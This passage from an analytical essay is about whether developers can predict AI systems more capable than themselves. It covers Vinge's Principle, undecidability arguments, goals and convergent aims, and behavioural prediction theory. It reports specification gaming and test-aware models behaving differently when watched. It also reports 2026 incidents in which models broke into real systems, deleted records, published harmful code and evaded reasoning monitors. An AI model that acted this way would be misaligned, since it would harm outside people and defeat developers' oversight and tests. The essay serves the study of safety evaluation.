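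A new agent's outcomes can likewise be easier to predict than its predecessor's, while the steps it takes are harder to predict. Suppose the old agent completes half of its tasks, which take 10 steps each, and the new one completes 99% of its tasks, which take 500 steps each. Both have a 1% chance per step of departing from the developer's forecast. If the developer forecasts success using each agent's success rate, the expected Brier score for outcomes improves from 0.25 to 0.0099, but the chance of correctly forecasting every step of a task falls from about 90% to less than 1%. Neither figure indicates the worst thing the new agent would do on an input that nobody has tried.

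## Whether developers can predict a system more able than they are

None of the people who built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play chess as well as it did. They could not have predicted all its moves, because anyone who could do that could play as well by making the same moves. They could still predict that it would try to win and that it would beat almost anyone. It is unclear how far developers can likewise predict the goals and success of agents that work outside a board game when they can't predict each action.

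### Sure of the result, unsure of the move

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, used Deep Blue as the main example in a general account of prediction. The account starts from Vinge's Principle, which holds that a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one when the task is too complicated for perfect play. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article in an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped write, adds that this applies to prediction without a machine's help. The principle is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a character with greatly amplified intelligence. An editor told Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

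According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, as a program gets stronger, people become less sure of its next move and more sure of the final result. This looks paradoxical, since the moves produce the result. The article illustrates the difference with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. On every turn, an observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is then the same for both players, but the observer should expect to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance of beating RandomBlue.

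Suppose that on each turn the observer assigns a total probability of 10% to moves that are serious mistakes, because they look as good to the observer as the others. Over 40 moves, RandomBlue has a 1.5% chance of avoiding every mistake. Deep Blue avoids nearly all of them. The observer can't tell which moves are mistakes but knows that Deep Blue usually can, and the probabilities for single moves don't include that knowledge.

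An observer should therefore interpret a surprising move differently depending on which player makes it. Deep Blue plays z instead of the expected move x only if it calculates that z is better. If z looked poor to the observer, it is probably better than it looks, and the observer should expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue plays z, the move is probably as poor as it looks. This reasoning fails when a strong program has a blind spot. Someone who watched KataGo ignore the threat to its ring of stones and assumed it had a good reason would have confidently predicted the wrong winner.

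In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable if a person can't hold all its possible strategies in mind. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the setting. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might play, but knows that the program won't knock over the board. At tic-tac-toe, even the most intelligent player can't beat someone who knows the basic strategy. In the strong form, people wouldn't recognise the agent's solution even if they saw it. Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house would understand a plan to run river water over its surfaces, but not a drawing of an air conditioner.

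Yudkowsky warned, when discussing the tic-tac-toe example, that every game runs on a computer in the real world, where an agent may have options that are not on the board. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar case from a 1997 contest between students' programs at the University of Texas at Austin. The programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, and one won many games by immediately playing a move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their record of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed.

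### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy argued in 2019 that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its final goals. He gave a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of such a system.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the system.
4. But the system is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

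The supposition has to be that a person predicts every decision correctly, or the second step wouldn't follow. Disproving that shows only that the person gets at least one wrong, which is compatible with being right 999 times in 1,000. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, marked the proof as not rigorous, questioned its definition of "superhuman" and noted that it leaves room for imperfect predictions that are precise enough to be useful. But high accuracy isn't always enough. A chess player might guess 90% of an engine's moves, because many moves are routine, and still lose every game because of the other 10%.

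The second step fails if the prediction takes too long. A reader of Arbital's article on Vinge's Principle commented that a person could in theory work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second. At one position a second, a person would need over 500 years to find a move that took the machine three minutes, which is too long for the prediction to be useful in a game.

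The proof's third step treats whatever produced the prediction as the person's own ability. But a developer who runs a copy of the system on the same input can learn its decision in advance without being any smarter. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* notes that AlphaGo samples moves at random while it searches, so a copy might choose differently. Developers can prevent this by giving the copy the same random numbers, though they still need to know the input. They could also train another AI model to forecast the system's decisions. The proof applies only to people without machines to help them.

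People can sometimes predict a stronger system exactly, even without using a machine. Kellin Pelrine knew how KataGo would respond to a ring attack because he had studied its weakness. Anyone can predict a superintelligent tic-tac-toe player's move when only one move avoids a loss. The contradiction in the last step arises only when the system's greater intelligence leads it to decide differently than a person would.

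An unaided person can't reliably find, in time to use them, the moves by which a stronger system outperforms people. This claim is close to Vinge's Principle with its qualifications. It supports the premise that more able systems find actions their developers would not have found, but it doesn't establish how fast prediction gets worse. Yampolskiy suggests, as a simple heuristic, that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system, but he offers no measurements to support this.

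Yampolskiy also concludes that unpredictability will forever make 100% safe AI impossible, but his proof doesn't show this, because a limit on what a system can do also covers actions that nobody predicted. If a chess program can only choose legal moves, its developers don't need to predict its moves to know that it won't delete their files. Making sure that the limit holds is difficult, as the students whose programs crashed discovered.

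### Arguments from undecidability

Other writers have drawn on the theory of computation. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a test, Halt(T, I), could determine whether any program T stops on any input I. Someone could then write a program that takes the text of any program and uses Halt to check whether that program stops when given its own text. The new program runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Given its own text, it would stop if and only if it didn't stop, so Halt can't exist.

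Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this result to harm. Suppose a test Harm(R, D) could always determine whether program R will harm people when given input D. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program called HaltHarm:

run T on I, then run HarmHumans().

HaltHarm runs a program, T, and then runs HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people. T runs in isolation and can't harm anyone by itself, so HaltHarm harms people if and only if T stops. A test that could always tell whether HaltHarm harms people would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent system could run any program and might receive any input, and they conclude that no procedure can reliably contain it.

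Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends Turing's result to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, such as ever printing the word "yes". No test for such a property can give the correct answer for every program.

These theorems are correct, but they concern a single test that has to be right about all programs and inputs. They don't prevent anyone from proving something about a particular program. Yampolskiy himself accepts this for an easy case in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), where he writes that developers can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code. The theorems also allow a test that sometimes returns "don't know" but is never wrong when it returns "safe". Developers could use such a test and refuse to run any program it doesn't mark "safe".

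An example from Alfonseca and colleagues illustrates the difference. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes the most symbols before stopping of any program its size. No method can find the busy beaver for every size. In 2016, the record for programs with five internal states was 4,098 symbols, written in 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved whether about 40 other programs of that size ever stop. In 2024, an online collaboration settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof, which showed that the record holder was the busy beaver.

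Alfonseca and colleagues respond that such verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, like those used in train scheduling, whereas a superintelligent system would have the state of the world as its input. This objection is serious, but it concerns how difficult a proof would be, which undecidability doesn't determine. Many agents also have fixed limits. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each word, so a developer who caps the number of words knows that the model will stop. It is much harder to find out whether the resulting action would harm anyone. The theorem doesn't address this, because it assumes from the start that a particular routine is harmful.

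The paper's conclusion is more cautious than its title. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any guarantee of safety and trust them for practical purposes. They think it isn't obvious that a superintelligent system would deserve the same trust, and they accept that computability theory can't answer that question.

### Predicting an agent from its goals

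The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a way to predict an agent's behavior from its goals and knowledge, without following its calculations, which he called the intentional stance. For example, an observer treats a chess computer as a player that wants to win and knows the rules and the position, then works out what such a player should do. This often gives the right move if the computer is no better at chess than the observer. If the computer is much better, the observer may still correctly predict who will win but will often fail to predict the computer's move.

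In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on a beach. He did not think this made prediction hopeless, and he proposed three ways to predict a superintelligent agent.

The first way to predict such a system is through its design. If developers can give an agent a particular, fixed goal, they can predict that it will pursue that goal, and a more intelligent agent will have more ways to do so. The second is through inheritance. An agent made by copying a human brain in detail might keep that person's motives, although Bostrom warns that copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt them.

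Bostrom's third way to predict an agent's behaviour is to look for convergent instrumental reasons, which are reasons to pursue aims that help with almost any final goal. An agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible has reason to obtain more computers, improve its technology and intelligence, keep running and stop anyone from changing its goal. An observer could predict these aims without knowing the agent's final goal. Bostrom argues that this kind of prediction becomes more useful as agents become more intelligent, because they are more likely to recognise what would help them.

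If Bostrom is right, greater capability makes some of an agent's aims easier to predict, but not the specific actions it will take. He emphasises that an agent could pursue these aims through clever plans that would not occur to people. The aims also depend on circumstances. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need to learn more, and one whose rivals have already taken the available resources may gain little by looking for more.

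Prediction through design has a more basic weakness because developers must know the system's goal. They can reward one goal and get another, as happened with the CoinRun agent, and inferring the goal from behaviour is also difficult. Inheritance is only a loose guide to current language models, which learn from human writing but are not copies of anyone's brain. Prediction from convergent reasons requires the least knowledge of the goal, but for that reason developers can't use it to distinguish an agent that wants computers for medical research from one that wants them to calculate pi.

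### Move 37

AlphaGo's developers at DeepMind knew that its goal was to win at Go, but they could not have predicted move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol by asking what a good player would do. AlphaGo's policy network had first learned from thousands of expert games how likely people are to choose each move. Fan Hui, a professional player who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo, reports on Google Arts & Culture that AlphaGo calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose move 37.

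AlphaGo played the move because its search weighed this probability against estimates of how likely each move was to lead to a win. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* infers that the estimate for move 37 must have been very high to outweigh such a low probability. A forecaster who relied on how humans play would almost certainly have missed the move, but could still have expected AlphaGo to win the game, which it did, based on its goal and ability.

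AlphaGo, the stronger player, likewise failed to predict Lee's move 78 two games later. A weaker player can therefore surprise a stronger one.

### Meeting the objective in an unforeseen way

Knowing the goal helps developers predict a system only if the system actually optimises that goal, and they can be wrong about that even when they wrote the goal themselves. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 accounts of surprises in digital evolution, a method in which a program repeatedly makes many randomly changed copies of candidate solutions and keeps those that score best. The table describes five of the cases.

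| What researchers wanted | What they scored | What evolution found |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated creatures that walk or crawl | Average speed over the ground for ten seconds | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over |
| A repaired sorting program | Whether the output was in order | A program that always returned an empty list |
| Programs with the correct output | How far the output differed from target files | A program that deleted the target files |
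| Smooth braking for aircraft landing on a ship | Low force in a simulation | A force so large that the computer recorded it as zero |
| A new low-energy structure of carbon atoms | Energy in a physicists' model | All the atoms at a single point |

A forecast that evolution would achieve a high score was correct in every case. The researchers wrongly assumed that a high score would come with the result they wanted. Fixing one gap between the score and that result didn't always help. When the physicists changed their model so that atoms could not share a point, the next results broke a different law of physics, and the physicists gave up on the project.

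None of these systems was more intelligent than the researchers. Evolution tried so many candidates that it found solutions too absurd for an expert to have thought of ruling out. Yudkowsky similarly argues that AI systems can surprise people by searching a different range of possibilities, even if they are less competent overall. So less capable systems can also act in unforeseen ways, and we can't tell from these cases whether such actions become more common as capability increases. We also can't tell how common they are, because Lehman and colleagues picked the best stories from 90 submissions. Lehman and colleagues warn that people tend to overestimate how predictable something was once they know it happened, which may be why many of the results look obvious now.

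### Checking a result that nobody foresaw

If developers can check a result before they rely on it, they may not need to predict it. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the conjecture compares two calculations on a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc.

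For an n × n table, a computer can calculate the determinant with a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The conjecture was that this is impossible for the permanent. Anthropic's model proved that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

exp(c(log n)^(4/3)), for some positive constant c.

Any fixed power nᵏ equals exp(k log n), and for any k, (log n)^(4/3) exceeds k log n once n is large enough. Computing the permanent therefore takes more operations than any fixed power of n. OpenAI's proof has the exponent 5/4 instead of 4/3.

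Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks the VP≠VNP proofs go far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before, according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. Both proofs nevertheless come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Anthropic's version has 73,000 lines and OpenAI's has 440,000, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Lean could not have discovered either argument, but to check one it only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones.

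People can know that a proof is correct without understanding it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some of them with Lean proofs. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans apparently understood almost none of them yet. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years on one of the problems, described a construction in its proof as "alien craziness". This is close to Yudkowsky's air conditioner, a solution that people can't recognise as one by looking at it, though they can establish that it works.

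Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the theorem people had in mind, so someone has to read that statement and its definitions. The researchers with the faulty sorting program had a similar problem, because their test checked only that the output was in order. It should also have checked that the output contained the same numbers as the input, which would have ruled out the empty list. A complete test for sorting fits in one sentence, but nobody knows how to write such a test for running a company or caring for a patient. A proof also does nothing until somebody uses it, while an agent that sends an email or moves money has already acted by the time anyone sees the consequences.

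### Limits on what the abler agent can foresee

A more able agent also has to make predictions, and some things are unpredictable for any intelligence. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue this in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* on the basis of chaos, the tendency of small uncertainties in some systems to grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measurements 1,000 times as precise extend a reliable forecast by only about 10 days, and measurements a million times as precise extend it by about 20. Weather forecasts become less accurate than historical averages after about 10 days. Greater intelligence can't remove the limit because no agent can measure anything with perfect precision.

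AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Greater intelligence is a large advantage in chess but not in tic-tac-toe, which people already play perfectly. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot more than a few bounces ahead, because the ball's path is chaotic.

Chaos lets developers rule out some of the plans that people imagine for a superintelligent system. In one story, a confined AI makes a remark that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice, which sets off a chain of events that ends with machines able to kill everyone. Too many links in that chain are chaotic for any agent to plan it. AI Impacts also suggests that chaos in the brain would make it impossible to simulate what a particular person will do, which would make people harder to manipulate. This is more speculative, because people often predict one another well enough with rough rules, and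 an AI system could learn those rules too.

However, chaos doesn't always make the agent easier to predict. Skill largely determines the result of a chess game, so an observer can be confident that the stronger player will win. When chance matters more, the observer may be unable to predict either the agent's actions or their outcome, though statistical forecasts are often still possible.

An agent can also succeed without much foresight if it keeps correcting its course. A pinball player can react faster, or aim away from the parts of the table where the ball's path is most chaotic. Someone trying to control the weather would have to adjust their methods every day as new uncertainties grew. An agent that works this way doesn't know at the start what it will do later, so even a developer who could read its entire plan wouldn't know its later actions.

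## What behaviour in tests reveals about behaviour elsewhere

Developers can rarely read an agent's plans, so they have to judge what it will do in untested situations from records of its behaviour in tests. One method is to infer the agent's goals and beliefs from the records and then apply Dennett's intentional stance to the new situation. This method has limits even for an observer with unlimited records.

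### Agents with a world model

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how far an agent's behaviour in tests can be used to predict its behaviour elsewhere. They assume that the agent behaves as if it had a world model (a set of beliefs about what causes what) and that it makes the decision with the best expected outcome according to that model. They make no claim about how the agent works inside.

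They also assume that the agent is competent in the environment where people have observed it. They call such an agent grounded, which means that for every decision d it could make there,

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V).

Here P_d(V) is the real probability of each possible combination of results V after decision d, and P̂_d(V) is the probability in the agent's world model. If the agent is grounded and the records include every decision, an observer can learn many of the agent's beliefs by measuring the real probabilities, without looking inside the agent. To predict what the agent will do in the tested environment, the observer only has to find out which decision is actually best.

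In a new environment, several world models may fit everything the observer has seen but imply different best decisions. An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it is not best in any of those models. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

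### Two treatments and a second drug

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that chooses between two treatments for a disease. The patient's blood pressure, Z, which is either 0 or 1, also matters. The agent learned in a hospital with five equally common kinds of patient, but the observer sees only blood pressure and results, not which kind each patient is. The hospital now wants to use the agent for patients who take a second drug, which always sets Z to 1. The table shows which patients do well (1) or badly (0) under treatments 0 and 1 in two possible world models.

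| Kind of patient | Z without the second drug | Without the drug, both models (treatment 0, treatment 1) | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Share who do well | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models match the hospital's records exactly, so an agent with either one is grounded. When patients take the second drug, an agent with model A chooses treatment 1 and an agent with model B chooses treatment 0. More records from the same hospital would not help the observer tell the two agents apart.

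The models make the same predictions for the first and fourth kinds of patient, who make up 40% of patients and whose Z was already 1. Half of them do well under treatment 0, which is 20% of all patients, and all of them do well under treatment 1. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond when Z is 1, and the agent might believe that all of them would do well or that none would. The share of all patients who do well could therefore be anything from 20% to 80% under treatment 0 and from 40% to 100% under treatment 1. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

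Theorem 1 in the paper is the general version of this calculation. Let q_d be the share of observed cases in which, under decision d, Z already had its new value. Let s_d be the share in which Z had that value and the result was also good. The agent's estimate for decision d in the new environment must lie between s_d and s_d + 1 − q_d. The observer can rule out a decision d* if and only if, for some other decision d,

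s_d − (s_d* + 1 − q_d*) > 0.

The inequality holds when the worst case for d beats the best case for d*. If the agent also sees information c about each case, s_d counts only the cases with that information, and each bound is divided by P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z), the largest share of cases that could have it. Whenever the inequality fails for every alternative, Bellot and colleagues can construct two world models that fit all the records, where d* is best in one but not in the other.

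The width of each range, 1 − q, is the share of observed cases that differ from the new environment. If 90% of the hospital's patients already had Z = 1, and 80% of those did well under treatment 1 but only 50% under treatment 0, the ranges would be 0.72 to 0.82 and 0.45 to 0.55. The observer could then be sure that the agent would choose treatment 1.

These are limits on what an observer can guarantee. The ranges allow for every world model that fits the records, however far-fetched. But an observer who considers some models more likely than others can still make a useful forecast. In the original example, betting on treatment 1 would be reasonable because its whole range is higher, and such bets might well get a good Brier score over many similar cases.

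### What makes the ranges narrower or wider

Observing the agent in several environments narrows the ranges, because each environment gives its own limits and the observer can use the tightest. Knowledge of causes also helps. If the observer knew that no hidden factor in the agent's world model affects both blood pressure and the result, the patients who already had Z = 1 would be representative of the rest. Half of them did well under treatment 0 and all did well under treatment 1, so the observer could predict that the agent would choose treatment 1.

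The agent must also know what has changed. If the staff tell it only that something about blood pressure will be different, it could believe almost anything about the difference. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer then can't rule out any decision, no matter what the records contain. It helps if the staff also tell the agent how common each blood pressure is among the new patients. In one version of the example, Z is 1 for 90% of an older group of patients, up from 40% in the original hospital. Given that figure, treatment 1 could be worse than treatment 0 by at most about 0.55 in the agent's view, compared with as much as 1 given only the vague warning. The observer still can't rule out either treatment. Agents in real use often have similarly limited information, since they may know they are working for a new customer but not how the customer's systems differ from those they have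 worked with before.

In this theory, assuming that an agent is competent makes its behaviour easier to predict. A perfectly grounded agent can believe that treatment 1 is worse than treatment 0 by at most 0.4 (0.4 against 0.8). If its beliefs about the original hospital may be wrong by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, that maximum rises to 0.55. Other things being equal, then, an observer can say more about a better-informed agent, which counts against the general claim that capability makes prediction harder. But once the agent is fully grounded, better information about the original hospital can't narrow the prediction any further, and in the example the agent could still choose either treatment. An agent can also be superhuman overall and still have false beliefs about one kind of position, as KataGo does.

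The observer also has to know the agent's goal, which someone watching the CoinRun agent would have misjudged. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical agent that has learned its own idea of health. If that idea is correct in at least 90% of the cases where the patient really does well, treatment 1 could still be worse by the agent's measure by up to 0.64. If the observer doesn't know how the agent's idea of health relates to the patient's actual health, they can't use the records to rule out any choice the agent might make.

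Even an observer who knows an agent's goal cannot infer some of its beliefs from its behaviour. One definition of fairness depends on whether a person would have done equally well had they belonged to another group, a situation that never occurs. If 60% of people in one group do well, the agent could believe that belonging to the other group would have changed that figure by anything from −60 to +40 percentage points. The range always includes zero, so nobody can show from behaviour alone that an agent considers its own decision unfair.

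### When a model recognises a test

Developers can vary details such as blood pressure or software tasks, but every case they try is still a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise when someone is testing it. It makes test results weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere, because a model that can tell tests from real use can behave differently in each.

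Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests as tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real. Its developers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%, while its users will experience 10%. If the next model recognises 99% of its tests and is otherwise the same, the measured rate falls to 0.1% but the rate for users stays at 10%. The theorem covers the extreme case, in which every test looks like a test. If Z is now whether a task looks real, then q is zero, and the tests alone cannot narrow the range for each decision, which runs from 0 to 1.

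In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the engines emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, uses this case to explain why good results in safety tests can mislead. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught Volkswagen by testing cars on the road and by finding the device that switched the controls on. AI developers can't safely run the equivalent of a road test, which would give a system a real chance to overpower people, and they don't understand networks well enough to find an equivalent device easily. If a change in training makes a model appear less deceptive, the model may have become more honest, better at deception, or better at judging when someone would catch it.

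A model can behave differently in tests than it does elsewhere without being deceptive. For example, it might take more risks when it classifies its situation as a simulation, because nothing there can be harmed. Tests would then make it look worse than it is.

Recent system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's test results, treat evaluation awareness as a serious limitation. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, lists it among the limits on what the company's alignment tests show about behaviour elsewhere. The company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. That is a large improvement if the new model behaves the same way when it sees no sign of a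 test, which the percentages can't show.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed two months later. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz takes this as evidence that safety is getting worse, because similar scores mean less if the tests have become more misleading. He also expects future models in the series to recognise every test unless OpenAI changes course. A comparison of two closely related models is limited evidence for such broad conclusions, but there is still reason to expect the trend to continue, since recognising a test takes the same skill at interpreting clues that makes a model useful. Evaluation awareness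 is also hard to measure, because a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it.

Developers can respond by making tests more realistic, and OpenAI has tried simulating a model's deployment before release. Developers can also check whether a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. If it doesn't, its test results may carry over to real use even if it recognises every test.

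### Models that mistook the real world for a simulation

In 2026, developers discovered cases of the opposite mistake. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described four in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each, a model was doing a security exercise that required it to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, because someone had configured the exercise wrongly.

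| Model | How it interpreted its surroundings | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Kept describing the real internet as a simulation | Published harmful code that outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Decided it was using a replica of the whole internet, then realised its mistake | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped |
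| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise | Attacked it, copied user data and deleted records |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet studied in depth | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where additional safeguards are running and nobody is telling the model to carry out an attack.

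In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had withdrawn that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Its researchers had shown each piece of evidence that Mythos 5 came across to a fresh copy of the model, in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly drawn that conclusion about only 1% during the incident.

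The researchers also restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record after editing what it had just seen. At one of these points, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs in either case, so its stated belief hardly affected what it did in this instance. It always abandoned its original route for publishing the code only when it received an explicit message that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the code in 22% of runs.

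A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model immediately in 90% of runs if it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% if it came three steps earlier. A developer who tested the reminder in short exchanges would therefore greatly overestimate how well it works in long tasks like these exercises, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

Anthropic's tests before release had given no indication that anything this serious was likely. Anthropic had never run an exercise that both was impossible to solve within the permitted limits and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. But earlier tests had revealed milder forms of the slanted reasoning and the recklessness. Developers could therefore have forecast the kind of behaviour, though they did not foresee its severity or what situation would trigger it.

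The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own test of Mythos 5, this time with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. In one run, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving harmful code. Here a test did reveal the problem and gave a rough estimate of how common it is, although with only 43 runs the true rate in that exercise could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The test was informative partly because it exposed real people to the model.

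Later models seem to behave better. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. This doesn't show whether they would hold back in a real system or mistake it for a simulation. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they recognise the test. More tests of the same kind can't settle this, because good results would fit both explanations.

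### An outside review of a developer's forecast

Developers also use test results to make broad forecasts about safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. One supporting claim was that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. The evidence for that claim included tests of the models' behaviour, but the report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

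METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, as a best guess. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than that safeguards or training had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

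This argument rests on what the models can do, so METR could reach its conclusion without knowing how they would behave outside tests. But the argument weakens as models become more capable, and developers will then have to rely more on forecasts of behaviour, which METR found poorly supported.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the whole industry lacks settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game the tests that developers use.

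### Looking inside the network

The natural alternative to relying on behaviour is to examine the network itself, which researchers call interpretability. In the medical example, an observer who could read from the agent's parameters whether it had model A or model B would know which treatment it would choose. Karnofsky also suggests interpretability as a way to detect deception, and thinks it would be much harder for a system to disguise its internal workings than to behave deceptively.

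Looking inside a network helps with prediction only if researchers can use what they find on familiar inputs to predict what the network will do on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* by training hundreds of small transformers on an artificial classification task. The networks learned different rules, but the differences became visible only on inputs unlike the training data, which is another example of underspecification.

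The researchers examined each network's attention patterns, which record how strongly it draws on each part of the input while processing another part. Networks whose attention followed a nested structure on familiar inputs tended to apply a nested rule to unfamiliar ones, so this simple inspection helped to predict behaviour that ordinary tests could not reveal. Surprisingly, the prediction worked even for networks that could still apply the rule after the researchers disabled those patterns, so the patterns were a sign of the rule rather than its cause.

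A sign like this is useful only if researchers have seen it accompany the behaviour in many similar networks. Li and colleagues had hundreds of such networks, but the developer of a leading language model has only a few earlier models, trained differently and at great expense, and may not know whether the same sign means the same thing in the next one.

Other results from small networks are mixed. The arrangement of features in toy networks predicted the best attacks on them well, but the CoinRun agent's critic was a poor predictor of where the agent would stop.

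Anthropic used its interpretability tools to study how large models behaved in the 2026 incidents. One tool turns the activity inside a network into a paragraph of ordinary language, and another measures how closely that activity resembles what usually precedes a particular word. They gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 was sometimes less sure that its surroundings were simulated than its writing suggested. Anthropic warns that the first tool can invent explanations and that results from both are hard to interpret. It trusted the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience with those, even though both depend on the model reporting its reasons accurately.

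A model's written reasoning is one of its outputs, not a direct view of the network's inner workings, and it can mislead whoever reads it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion, that everything was simulated. A separate set of monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. These monitors only have to recognise a harmful action and don't need to forecast it.

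## Unforeseen effects of training

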